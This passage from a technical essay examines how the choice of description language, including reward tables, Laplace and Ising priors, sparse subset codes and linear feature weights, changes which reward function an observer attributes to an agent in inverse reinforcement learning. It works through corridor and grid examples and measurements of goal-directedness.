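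1. Express the value of each state, meaning the return from there if the agent keeps following the observed policy, as a weighted sum of the table's entries.
2. Require that in every state the observed action leads to at least as much value as any other action.
3. Keep every entry between −Rmax and Rmax.
4. Among the remaining tables, find the one that maximises the following quantity, where a state's margin is the gap in value between the observed action and the next best:

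(sum of the margins over all states) − λ × (sum of the absolute values of the entries)

The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty on non-zero rewards. Penalising the sum of absolute values, known as the L1 norm, tends to push entries to exactly zero.

In the corridor, let r₁ to r₄ be the entries. With γ = ½, the four margins add up to 3.5r₄ − 0.5r₃ − r₂ − 2r₁. The best setting for each entry then depends only on whether its coefficient is larger than λ. With Rmax = 1 the solutions are:

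| λ | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 to 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 to 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent behaves the same way in every row, but the attributed goal changes from "reach cell 4 and avoid everywhere else" to "reach cell 4" and then to no goal. Zhu and colleagues prove that every problem has a critical λ above which the resulting table is all zeros. They suggest setting λ just below this value to get the simplest useful table, which in the corridor rewards only cell 4.

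In a test on a 16-by-16 grid where one move in ten went in a random direction, the best actions under the program's recovered table matched the true best actions in 94% of cells. The recovered and true tables agreed less well. Their cosine similarity was 0.85, where 1 means the tables are proportional and an unrelated table would score about 0.

### Four priors and their bits

Suppose the observer rounds rewards to steps of size δ and models the entries with a probability density p. An entry r then has a probability of about p(r) × δ and takes about −log₂ p(r) − log₂ δ bits to describe. The rounding term −log₂ δ is the same for every entry, so p determines which tables have short descriptions.

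In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir propose four probability densities for rewards and apply them to each state independently. The uniform density is for observers who know nothing about the rewards. The Gaussian and Laplace densities suit environments where most states have negligible rewards. The Beta density has peaks at both ends of the range and suits planning problems, where most states have low rewards and a few goal states have high ones.

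Consider two tables for the corridor, a single-goal table (0, 0, 0, 4) and a spread table (0, 1, 1, 2). Both make right the only best action in every cell, and both add up to 4. With σ = 1 for the Gaussian and Laplace densities, the four priors compare them as follows:

| Prior | Shorter table | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Neither | 0 bits |
| Gaussian | Spread | 7.2 bits |
| Laplace | Neither | 0 bits |
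| Beta | Single-goal | 3.3 bits |

Under the Gaussian prior, an entry's description length grows with the square of the reward, so one large entry takes longer to describe than several small ones. The Beta figure is for an observer who divides the range from 0 to 4 into five equal intervals, and finer rounding would widen the gap. If the agent chooses a best action with a fixed probability, its behaviour gives no evidence for one table over the other. An observer with the Gaussian prior then favours the spread table by about 150 to 1, and one with the Beta prior favours the single goal by about 10 to 1.

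### The L1 penalty as a code length

The standard Laplace density is (1/2σ)e^(−|r|/σ), where σ sets the typical size of a reward. Taking −log₂ of it and adding up the entries gives the length of the whole table:

L(R) = N log₂(2σ/δ) + (1/(σ ln 2)) × Σ|R(s)|

The first term is the same for all tables with N entries. The second is Ng and Russell's penalty, expressed in bits. Each σ of reward, positive or negative, adds about 1.44 bits, no matter which entry it is in.

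Ramachandran and Amir's paper prints the density with 2σ in the exponent but keeps the factor 1/(2σ). The area under that curve is 2 instead of 1, so the resulting lengths are one bit too short per entry and no prefix code can achieve them. This error is the same for every entry, so it doesn't affect comparisons between tables of the same size.

Ramachandran and Amir state, without proof, a theorem that connects the two methods. If the agent's policy is optimal and the observer knows all of it, Ng and Russell's method returns the most probable reward function under a Laplace prior. The connection is easy to see if the probability of the behaviour is proportional to e^(β × total margin), where β measures how reliably the agent picks good actions. The logarithm of the posterior probability is then β times the total margin, minus Σ|R(s)|/σ, plus a constant. Dividing by β gives Ng and Russell's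 objective with λ = 1/(βσ).

So λ combines an assumption about the agent (β) with one about the language (σ). With β = 1 and a Laplace code with σ = ⅓, λ is 3, and the answer for the corridor is a reward in cell 4 alone. If β stays at 1, raising σ to ⅔ adds a penalty in cell 1, and lowering σ to ¼ gives zero reward in every cell.

The theorem has limits. A real choice probability levels off near 1 instead of continuing to grow with the margin, so a more realistic model of a noisy agent can lead to a different table. The match also applies only to the version of the method with the penalty. Choi and Kim show in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Ng and Russell's separate algorithm for sampled trajectories corresponds to a uniform prior.

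### Experiments that change only the prior

Ramachandran and Amir used adventure games to test a prior with more structure. In these games, an agent explores a dungeon, collects treasure and avoids guards and traps. A state is a list of binary features that record the agent's position and facts such as whether it has a key or a door is locked. States that differ in one feature are neighbours, and neighbours often have similar rewards. For example, picking up the treasure is worth the same whether or not the door is locked.

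To express this, they borrowed the Ising model from the physics of magnets:

P(R) ∝ exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s))

The first sum covers all pairs of neighbours and the second covers all states. J sets how strongly neighbours influence each other, and H shifts the overall level of reward. With these signs, J must be negative for similar neighbours to be more probable. If J is −0.7 and H is 0, two neighbours that both have reward 1 make the table's description about one bit shorter than if one of them had reward 0. Rewards of 1 and −1 make it about one bit longer. The number of bits needed for an entry therefore depends on the entries around it.

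Ramachandran and Amir compared the Ising prior with the uniform and Gaussian priors for N from 10 to 1,000, and measured how far each recovered table was from the true one. They report that the Ising prior did significantly better, but show this only as curves on a graph. The comparison is direct evidence that the code changes which reward function an observer recovers. It doesn't show that the Ising prior is better in general, because they chose it to fit the correlations they expected in these games.

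Ramachandran and Amir's other experiment is harder to interpret. On random environments with Gaussian rewards, their method with a uniform prior recovered better tables than Ng and Russell's. But the two methods also differ in how they model the agent and how they choose a table. Ramachandran and Amir report the average table, weighted by posterior probability, while Ng and Russell's method returns a single best one.

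Choi and Kim argue that the average table can be a bad summary, because it includes many tables that do not fit the behaviour. In their example, five states form a chain with true rewards of 0.1, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the observer has to infer only the first and last. The average table gives the wrong best action in the first state, even though the prior is centred on the true rewards. With a uniform prior, it gives the wrong action in the first two states. The most probable table gives the right action everywhere in both cases. This supports using the most probable table, which also minimises the total number of bits.

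Choi and Kim also give figures for a change of prior alone. They drew a random reward for every cell of a grid, recorded ten trajectories of 50 steps, and searched for the most probable table under a uniform and a Gaussian prior. Lower numbers are better:

| Grid | Prior | Distance from true table | Return lost by the resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 × 24 | Uniform | 13.87 | 1.06 |
| 24 × 24 | Gaussian | 2.40 | 0.40 |
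| 32 × 32 | Uniform | 18.21 | 2.17 |
| 32 × 32 | Gaussian | 3.17 | 0.87 |

The Gaussian prior had an advantage because the rewards were drawn from it. The distances may also overstate how well it did. Choi and Kim give the variance of the rewards as 0.1, in which case a table of zeros would be about 7.6 from the truth on the smaller grid. If 0.1 was instead the standard deviation, a table of zeros would be about 2.4 and 3.2 from the truth on the two grids, almost exactly the Gaussian results. The Gaussian prior may then have achieved its smaller distances mostly by making every entry small. Its lower loss of return is better evidence, because a table of zeros gives no basis for choosing between actions.

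*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a similar effect for the L1 norm. When the search limited the sum of the rewards' absolute values, it recovered rewards much closer to the expert's. According to the paper, this is because the limit tends to produce sparse rewards, which suited the true reward in that test.

### Shrinking the rewards

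Halving every reward halves the L1 penalty without changing which policy is best. If the agent always acts optimally, an observer can therefore keep shortening the description by shrinking the rewards toward zero. With σ = 1, a reward of 4 in the last cell adds 5.8 bits to the all-zero table, while a reward of 0.04 in the same cell adds 0.06 bits, although an optimal agent behaves the same way under both.

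Ng and Russell's program does not shrink the table's entries gradually, because the margins and the penalty both scale with the entries. If a table has a positive score, doubling its entries doubles the score, so the solution grows until it reaches Rmax. If every non-zero table has a negative score, the solution is zero. The corridor's answer therefore jumps from a full reward to zero at λ = 3.5, and, as Zhu and colleagues note, Rmax affects the size of the non-zero entries but not their positions.

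*On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) rules out the zero solution by requiring the observed action to beat every other action by a fixed margin, and then minimises the L1 norm. The margin requirement can change the goal attributed to the agent. Suppose the margin must be at least 1 in every cell of the corridor. Cell 1 is so far from cell 4 that a reward in cell 4 alone would have to be 4 to produce this margin in cell 1. Giving cell 4 a reward of 1 and cell 1 a penalty of 0.75 lowers the L1 norm to 1.75. The resulting reward function implies that the agent dislikes cell 1 as well as liking cell 4.

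Another remedy is to assume that the agent makes mistakes, and makes fewer of them when the differences in reward are larger. Smaller rewards then imply more random actions, so an observer who scales down the rewards in the table saves bits on the table but needs more bits to encode a consistent record of behaviour. This works only if the observer fixes the rationality parameter β in advance, because doubling β cancels the effect of halving the rewards.

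### Dividing the states

The length of a table also depends on how finely the observer divides the world into states. Suppose a lamp in the corridor switches on and off by itself, and the observer counts "lamp on" and "lamp off" as different states. A plain table then has eight entries instead of four and is twice as long. Every reward function that ignores the lamp repeats each entry. Under a Laplace prior, this doubles the difference in length between any two such functions and squares their prior odds. In the adventure games, ten binary features make 1,024 states.

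Uneven division can reverse the order of two goals. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an agent that moves from A to B because it either likes B or dislikes A. In the corridor, "cell 4 is good" is the table (0, 0, 0, 1), and "the other cells are bad" is (−1, −1, −1, 0). The second table is the first with 1 subtracted from every entry, so the two always lead to the same behaviour. With σ = 1, the first table is 2.9 bits shorter, which gives it prior odds of about 7 to 1 over the second.

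If cell 4 contains a dial that turns by itself through ten positions, and each position counts as a separate state, the table for "cell 4 is good" needs ten entries of 1. The table for "the other cells are bad" still needs only three entries of −1. The second table is now 10.1 bits shorter, which gives it odds of about 1,100 to 1. The agent and its behaviour are the same, but the observer has changed the attribution by dividing cell 4 into more states.

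The Ising prior reduces this effect, since two states that differ only in an irrelevant feature are neighbours, and equal rewards on neighbours take fewer bits to describe. But the table still needs an entry for every state. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) can use exact tables and Gaussian priors on small grids, but it uses a neural network to learn from the raw pixels of Atari games, where a table would need an entry for every possible image.

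## Sparse indicators of a few rewarded states

A sparse indicator lists only the states, or the transitions between states, that have a reward, and everything else has reward 0. Goals with few rewarded states therefore have short descriptions, even in a large environment. A table, by contrast, uses as many bits for a state with no reward as for the goal.

### The subset code

To describe a reward function this way, an observer sends the number k of rewarded states, then which k of the N states they are, and then their rewards. The number k can be anything from 0 to N, so it takes log₂(N + 1) bits. There are C(N, k) = N!/(k!(N − k)!) ways to choose k states from N, so picking one of them takes log₂ C(N, k) bits. With b bits for each reward, the total is

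L(R) = log₂(N + 1) + log₂ C(N, k) + kb

If every rewarded state has the same known reward, such as 1, then b is 0. In *Revisiting enumerative two-part crude MDL for Bernoulli and multinomial distributions*, Boullé, Clérot and Hue (2016) study this case as a code for strings of zeros and ones. The prior that matches this code makes every k equally probable and, for a given k, every set of k states equally probable.

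In the four-cell corridor, a plain table could not distinguish a reward in cell 4 alone from a reward in cells 2 and 4. The subset code takes 4.3 bits for the single cell and 4.9 for the pair, because there are four single cells and six pairs. A 20-cell corridor has 20 single cells and 190 pairs, so the prior odds favor a given single cell over a given pair by 9.5 to 1.

The savings are larger on a 16-by-16 grid, which has 256 cells:

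| Rewarded cells | Bits to say which cells | Total if every reward is 1 | Total with 8-bit rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| 2 | 15 | 23 | 39 |
| 5 | 33 | 41 | 81 |
| 16 | 83 | 91 | 219 |
| 128 | 252 | 260 | 1,284 |
| 256 | 0 | 8 | 2,056 |

A plain table of N = 256 cells takes 256 bits if each reward is 0 or 1, and 2,048 bits with 8-bit rewards. In a list of only the rewarded cells, adding a cell to the k already listed takes log₂((N − k)/(k + 1)) + b more bits, where b is the number of bits for its reward. Leaving out b, the first cell adds 8 bits and the second adds about 7, because the order of the list doesn't matter. Once more than half the cells are rewarded, identifying the unrewarded ones takes fewer bits, so the total number of bits needed for locations falls as more cells are rewarded.

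On this grid, the subset code is shorter than the one-bit table for only about 2% of the possible reward functions, written as strings of zeros and ones. Boullé and colleagues find that this share shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the length n of the string grows.

The code length also doesn't depend on how the rewarded cells are arranged. Sixteen rewarded cells take 91 bits whether they form a row, a diagonal or a random scatter. Grünwald notes that a general programming language can compress a string that repeats 0001 much further than an irregular string with about the same share of ones. In the subset code, however, rewarding every fourth cell of the grid takes 212 bits, the same as rewarding any other 64 cells.

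The shortest description is the empty list, which gives every state the same reward. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) points out that anything can be modelled as an agent with a constant utility function, but that such a model makes neither false nor informative predictions. As in the corridor, enough consistent behaviour outweighs the extra bits needed to name a goal. If an agent with four moves takes a best one with probability 0.9, five steps along a narrow passage with one best move at each step are enough to outweigh the 8 bits that name the right goal cell. On open ground, where two moves are often equally good, it takes about ten steps.

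An observer can also change the prior on k or on the locations. *KG-MDL (2023)*, which describes patterns in knowledge graphs, encodes integers of unknown size with a code that has no upper limit. A similar code for k could shorten the descriptions of short lists. For locations, an observer could use a training distribution like those in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026). On an 8-by-8 grid, one training scheme draws all 64 goals equally often, which corresponds to 6 bits each. Another draws an edge cell 70% of the time, which corresponds to 5.3 bits for each edge cell and 6.9 for each interior cell. An observer with that prior considers any given edge cell three times as likely as any given interior cell.

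### What counts as zero

Adding a constant to every reward can change how many rewards are non-zero. In *DISCOVER* (2025), the "sparse" reward is −1 in every state outside the goal and 0 inside it, so the 256-cell grid with one goal cell has 255 non-zero entries. With 8-bit rewards, the description takes 2,056 bits. Adding 1 to every entry leaves only the goal non-zero and shortens the description to 24 bits, but doesn't change behaviour in an environment that never ends. If the observer sends a default reward first and then lists only the exceptions, both versions take 32 bits.

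Potential shaping can also make a sparse reward function less sparse. In the four-cell corridor, the original reward function is non-zero for two of the eight state-action pairs, while the shaped version is non-zero for four. With 8-bit rewards, the shaped version takes 17 more bits to describe.

A fair comparison should therefore use the sparsest equivalent of each reward function. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) searched for one automatically. They took a 10-by-10 grid with a reward of 1 on a single goal square and added shaping based on the distance to the goal. They then searched over potentials for the version with the smallest average absolute reward, the quantity that a Laplace prior penalises, and recovered something close to the original. They minimised this average rather than the number of non-zero rewards because gradient descent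 can't work on a count. Rewards learned from demonstrations or preferences stayed noisy after the search, so a count of their non-zero entries will mostly measure noise.

### Four balloons in a grid world

In the grid world used by Orseau and colleagues, an object moves up, down, left or right among walls and four balloons. Each goal gives a reward of 1 for reaching one balloon and 0 everywhere else. They gave each balloon a two-bit code, which is a very small sparse language. The observer knows in advance that k is 1 and that only four locations are possible, so the code can't express any other goal.

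Orseau and colleagues wanted to know whether the object is an agent pursuing a goal or a "device", which reacts only to the kind of cell in front of it and its own last move. Six kinds of cell and four moves make 24 situations, so there are 4^24 fixed rules, and specifying one takes 48 bits. For devices, they averaged over all the ways of choosing moves in each situation instead of picking a single rule. For agents, they averaged over the four goals and the error rate. They gave agents and devices a prior probability of ½ each.

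They report natural logarithms, which the table converts to bits:

| Behaviour | Bits as a device | Bits as an agent | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 | Near 0 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 | 0.999 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 120.5 | 103.9 | Near 1 |
| Turning whenever a wall is in front | 29.0 | 65.7 | Near 0 |
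| Changing goals midway | 93.0 | 43.7 | Near 1 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 | 0.08 |

The detour to the blue balloon still counts as goal-directed because the balloon is hard to reach by simple reactions. For the object that changed goals, the agent model allowed a switch at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). Each switch lengthens the description, by about 6 bits at step 19. Without switching, the agent description would take 132.9 bits and the device description would be shorter. In the random case, choosing uniformly among four moves would take exactly 200 bits, so neither description captured any pattern.

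The result for the magenta balloon depends on the length of the list of candidate goals. If the list contained all 256 cells of a 16-by-16 grid, specifying that goal would take 8 bits instead of 2, and the odds in favour of an agent could fall from about 940:1 to about 15:1.

The wall-following result depends on the list even more. Orseau and colleagues say that a simple reactive rule removes the impression that this object wants to avoid walls. But their calculation shows only that the rule fits better than seeking a balloon, because avoiding walls is not one of the four goals on the list.

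### An interpreter among the devices

Orseau and colleagues also consider much larger sets of devices and goals. If the observer describes devices in a universal language and ignores running time, as the Solomonoff prior does, one of the devices is a planner that reads a reward function and acts on it. If the planner takes c bits, any agent whose reward function takes l bits is also a device of about l + c bits. The agent description can therefore be at most about c bits shorter than the shortest device description, however long the observer watches.

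A speed prior, which also penalises computation time, weakens this limit but creates the opposite problem. It penalises devices for every computation but doesn't penalise the agent description for planning, so if any device can be rewritten as an agent, everything may look like an agent. As a possible correction, Orseau and colleagues suggest giving a reward function u of length l(u) a prior weight of 2^(−2l(u)) instead of 2^(−l(u)), so that each of its bits counts twice.

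On the 256-cell grid, an arbitrary policy with four moves takes 512 bits to list, and a reward function that rewards exactly those moves takes about as many. Doubling the reward function's length raises it to 1,024 bits, so the device description can be shorter even with its time penalty. Doubling the length for a single goal cell raises it only from 16 bits to 32, which is still far shorter than most policies that reach that cell from everywhere.

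The factor of two is only an example, and Orseau and colleagues do not test it. Doubling every length also squares the prior odds, which changes which goal the observer attributes to an agent. A goal that rewards one particular cell is normally about 130 times as probable as a goal that rewards one particular pair of cells, but with the doubled exponent it is about 16,000 times as probable.

### Sampling policies from sparse rewards

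Orseau and colleagues start with a list of goals. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask instead whether a policy looks like the product of some sparse reward function, without specifying which. They use sparsity as a computable replacement for the Kolmogorov complexity in Kosoy's measure. They compare three ways to generate a policy:

- **Uniform policy sampling:** pick a random action in each state.
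- **Uniform reward sampling:** draw a random reward between −1 and 1 for every transition, then pick a policy that is optimal for those rewards.
- **Uniform sparsity sampling:** draw a number k between 1 and the number of transitions N, choose k transitions at random, give them random rewards and all others zero, then pick an optimal policy.

Uniform sparsity sampling is the subset code turned into a lottery. Each set of k transitions comes up with probability 1/(N × C(N, k)), which corresponds to log₂ N + log₂ C(N, k) bits. The goal-directedness of a policy π is then a ratio:

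G(π) = P(π | sparsity sampling) / P(π | policy sampling)

The base-2 logarithm of G is the number of bits saved by encoding a policy under sparsity sampling instead of uniform policy sampling. With 10 states and 4 actions, every policy takes 20 bits under uniform policy sampling. A policy with a G of 8 takes 17 bits under sparsity sampling. The 17 bits are calculated from the policy's total probability, summed over every reward function for which it might be chosen, so a high G doesn't identify a goal.

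Xu and Rivera also use two other ratios, whose product is G. The ratio of reward sampling to policy sampling measures whether a policy looks optimal for anything. The ratio of sparsity sampling to reward sampling measures whether the rewards behind the policy look sparse.

Computing G directly is impractical, since it would mean going through all the reward functions for which a policy is optimal. Xu and Rivera train a classifier instead. They generate half of the policies by each of two methods and train the classifier to estimate the probability p that a given policy came from the more goal-directed one. With equal numbers of each, Bayes' rule gives

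p = P(π | sparsity sampling) / [P(π | sparsity sampling) + P(π | policy sampling)]

and rearranging gives G = p/(1 − p). A policy that the classifier rates at 0.9 has a score of 9, a saving of about 3.2 bits.

### Ten thousand small environments

Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 random environments with 10 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Transitions were deterministic, and every state had at least one action that left the agent where it was. They computed an optimal policy for half of the environments and assigned random policies to the rest. The classifiers' task was to distinguish the optimal policies from the random ones without access to the rewards.

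The most predictive feature was whether the policy stayed in place. The number of states directly reachable from the states it visited ranked second, and the number of steps before it entered a loop ranked third. Optimal policies stayed in place less often and kept more states within reach. Combining features raised accuracy by only about 0.01 to 0.04, and a neural network did little better than logistic regression.

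These features make sense because an agent that seeks one rewarding spot should stay in place there and keep moving elsewhere, while a random policy stays put in at least a quarter of the states on average. But the features separate optimal policies from random ones, which is easier than separating sparse rewards from dense ones. When Xu and Rivera tried to separate sparse from dense rewards in these environments, their classifiers failed. One likely reason is that they drew k uniformly between 1 and the number of transitions, so their "sparse" reward functions rewarded about half of the transitions on average. Always setting k to 1 would make the rewards much sparser, but most policies would then score zero because no single rewarded transition makes them optimal.

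The score also depends on the environment. When actions led to random states with random probabilities, 10,000 random reward functions produced almost as many different optimal policies. The most common policy appeared at most three times, and sparser rewards did not change this. In such an environment, it is hard to tell from a policy whether the agent has a goal.

Xu and Rivera also tried Taxi, a standard test environment with 500 states in which a driver picks up and drops off a passenger. They trained 50 policies on rewards in about 1% of the states and 50 on rewards in all of them, and some classifiers separated the two groups well. But the classifiers labeled policies trained on Taxi's own reward as products of dense rewards. Xu and Rivera suggest this is because a delivery is rewarded only once, while a policy trained on random sparse rewards can circle back and collect them repeatedly.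 Taxi also subtracts 1 for almost every step, so its reward is dense unless the observer treats −1 as the default. In another test, Xu and Rivera altered 70 to 80 actions so that the policies got stuck in loops, but the classifiers' ratings hardly changed. They call these tests inconclusive.

### From sparse rewards to sparse losses

In their last experiment, Xu and Rivera fine-tuned copies of Llama-2-7B, an open language model from Meta, on school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. Some copies learned from their errors on every token, the unit of text that the model predicts. Others learned from their errors on only one or ten randomly chosen tokens in each sequence. They then trained a classifier to recognise the kind of training from the models' internal activations.

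The classifier also worked on models fine-tuned on a different set of mathematics problems. It rated the one-token models as the most sparsely trained, followed by the ten-token models and then the all-token models. Xu and Rivera report accuracy above 70% for the dense loss. The classifier also labelled a model trained on preferences between answers as sparse with about 66% accuracy.

This is probably weak evidence about goals. In a sparse reward function, few outcomes matter, whereas a sparse loss gives feedback on few tokens at a time. Because Xu and Rivera chose the tokens at random, the average loss favours the same predictions in all three cases, and the sparse versions are mainly noisier. The classifier may have learned to recognise noisy training. Xu and Rivera warn that it may be picking up side effects of fine-tuning, and they tested only one type of model. They presented the work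 as a workshop poster and describe its results as preliminary.

### Criticism and later work

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticise the idea of finding goals inside a model because many different internal arrangements can produce the same goal-directed behaviour, so a classifier trained on some of them may not recognise others. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks on one of two tasks, then used a classifier to predict from the weights which task each network had learned. It did no better than chance. This is weaker evidence against Xu and Rivera's language-model test than it looks, because Xu and Rivera used activations instead of weights, and their models all started from the same base model.

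Other researchers have mostly measured goal-directedness without using sparsity. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure for a known utility function or a chosen class of utility functions. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues, 2025) examines how far a model uses its capabilities towards a given goal.

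In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite Xu and Rivera but also start from a known goal. They told the language model GPT-OSS-20B to reach one cell on grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and compared its moves with the best ones. Its accuracy fell as the grids grew and obstacles became denser. In one version, the grid contained a key that opened nothing. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key.

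Arghal and colleagues treat the key as a distraction. An observer using the subset code could encode it as a second rewarded cell, which on a 15-by-15 grid would add about 7 bits plus the bits for its reward. If the record contained enough detours, the longer list of rewarded cells would become the better explanation. The code can describe a distraction only as a goal or as random error.

### Reaching a place and maintaining a condition

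A sparse reward suits the goal of reaching a particular place better than the goal of keeping some broad condition true. Jenner and Gleave note that a dense reward can still be easy to understand, for example if it takes one value in one region and another everywhere else.

Suppose an agent on the 256-cell grid gets a reward of 1 for every step that ends in the left half. A program can express this with one comparison, but the subset code needs 260 bits to list the 128 cells, compared with 8 bits for no reward. The agent's moves are informative only beside the midline, where one of the four moves would take it out of the left half. With an error rate of 0.1, each visit there makes up about a quarter of a bit of the difference. The agent would have to make about 960 such visits before the observer preferred the correct goal to no goal, compared with five steps for a single goal cell in a passage.

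Some goals of this kind have short descriptions. "Stay out of cell 7" needs only one entry with a negative reward. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes tasks in which every step earns the same positive reward and the agent tries to prolong the episode. On the 256-cell grid, that reward function takes 8 bits if all rewards are known to be 1, and 2,056 bits if each cell has its own 8-bit reward. Neither figure includes the conditions that end the episode, which are part of the description of the environment.

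A more specific goal can have a shorter description. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how an observer could tell a goal from a narrower version of it, such as wanting cheese from wanting one particular piece of cheese. The narrower goal takes longer to state in words, but in the subset code, "reach the top row" takes 91 bits and "reach the top-left corner" takes 16. If the agent always starts in the left-hand column and walks straight up, both goals explain its moves equally well, and the shorter description will make the observer almost certain that the goal is the corner.

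A goal with a short list of rewarded states can still be hard to learn. *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (2026) studies an agent that has to finish its movement close to a target, and links slow learning to how small the target is, not to how late the reward comes. If the observed agent had limited training, an observer who prefers the sparsest reward may favour one the agent would have struggled to learn.

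The penalty for broad conditions grows quickly when each state records many facts. In an adventure game with 1,024 states, the player holds the treasure in half of them. The subset code uses 1,029 bits to mark these states as rewarded, five more than a plain table with one bit per state.

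## Weights on a list of features

One of the adventure game's ten binary features records whether the player has the treasure, so an observer who can refer to features by name can describe the treasure reward in a few bits, instead of the 1,029 bits used by the subset code.

A linear reward function is a weighted sum of features:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_dφ_d(s)

Each feature φᵢ assigns a number to every state, such as 1 if the player holds the treasure and 0 otherwise, and its weight wᵢ is the reward per unit of that feature. The writer and the reader of a description share the list of features, known as the feature dictionary, so the description contains only the weights. With d features and b bits per weight, the description takes d × b bits.

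If most weights are zero, it is shorter to name the k features with non-zero weights. This is the subset code again, applied to features instead of states:

L(R) = log₂(d + 1) + log₂ C(d, k) + kb

"Holding the treasure gives a reward" takes 6.8 bits if non-zero weights are always 1, and 14.8 bits with an 8-bit weight.

Neither formula contains the number of states, because the features supply a value for any state. If the game had 20 binary features instead of ten, it would have about a million states. A table with one bit per state would take about a million bits, but the treasure reward would take only 8.7 bits when written as weights on the features.

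Dividing the states more finely doesn't change the length either. In a table, adding a ten-position dial to cell 4 reversed the attribution from "cell 4 is good" to "the other cells are bad". With one feature for being in cell 4 and another for being elsewhere, each goal needs one weight, with or without the dial. The problem returns if the dictionary has a separate feature for each dial position.

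Description length also depends on the units of the features. Under a Laplace prior on the weights with σ = 1, a weight of 3 per metre takes 4.3 bits more to describe than a weight of zero. The same preference expressed as 0.03 per centimetre takes only 0.04 bits more. Features therefore need a common scale before their weights can be compared.

### Grids and drivers

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that an expert's reward is linear in known features, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Vroman, 2014) describes a known set of features as a basic assumption of the field.

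Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights w, the expected return of a policy π is w · μ(π), where μ(π) lists the expected discounted total of each feature under π. Two policies with the same totals therefore have the same return whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng search for a policy whose totals match the expert's. The number of demonstrations that guarantees a good match grows slightly faster than the number of features and doesn't depend on the number of states.

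They tested the method on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, where each move had a 30% chance of going in a random direction. They divided the grid into 64 square regions, with one feature per region, and gave each region a 10% chance of having a positive reward. For a typical reward function with six rewarded regions, the description lengths with 8-bit rewards are:

| Language | Bits |
|---|---|
| Table with one entry per cell | 131,072 |
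| Subset code on cells | About 19,650 |
| All 64 weights | 512 |
| Only the six non-zero weights | 80 |

The method approached the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than methods that copied the expert's actions. It needed even fewer when Abbeel and Ng specified which regions had rewards, information that accounts for 32 of the 80 bits.

Their second test was a highway simulator with 15 features, five for the car's position across the road and ten for the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the method reproduced every style. Three of the styles show what the weights add to a record of behaviour:

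| Style | Share of time in collision | Weight on collisions | Weight on middle lane | Weight on right lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid other cars, prefer the right lane | 0 | −0.077 | 0.008 | 0.032 |
| Leave the road, but return to hit cars in the right lane | 0.06 | 0.108 | −0.067 | 0.059 |
| Stay in the middle lane and ignore other cars | 0.06 | 0.009 | 0.813 | −0.510 |

The last two drivers collided equally often, but the weights correctly show that collisions were a goal for one and almost irrelevant to the other. The method doesn't guarantee this. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that matching the expert's feature totals is enough to imitate the expert but does not determine the weights. The result also depends on having features for the distance to other cars. With only the five position features, an observer would have to describe the second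 driver as liking both the right lane and the verge.

### Charging for the dictionary

A description of 80 bits is short only because it relies on 64 regions that are already defined. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) repeats Ng and Russell's argument that linear rewards are generally sufficient because the features can contain any non-linear part. Putting the non-linear part in the features moves the complexity into the dictionary, which the d × b formula doesn't include.

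Research on compression has long included the model's parameters in the description length. *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011) states that a complete description must include them, and that their length depends on the size of the class of possible models. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) splits the total into the remaining error, the weights, and a penalty for each dictionary entry that is used at all.

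Suppose an observer of the 256-cell grid has a dictionary of eight regions, one of which is the left half. Written as plain tables, the regions take 8 × 256 = 2,048 bits. Picking one of them as the rewarded region takes 6.2 bits. The observer can account for the dictionary in three ways:

| Charge for the dictionary | Bits for one agent | Average bits over 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 6 | 6 |
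| Once | 2,054 | 27 |
| In every attribution | 2,054 | 2,054 |

The subset code needs 260 bits to specify a reward for the left half. If the observer doesn't count the dictionary's length, the feature language is shorter from the first agent. If the observer counts it once for all agents, the feature language becomes shorter in total at the ninth agent, assuming that each agent's reward function rewards a region of this size that is in the dictionary. If the observer counts it again for every agent, the feature language is never shorter.

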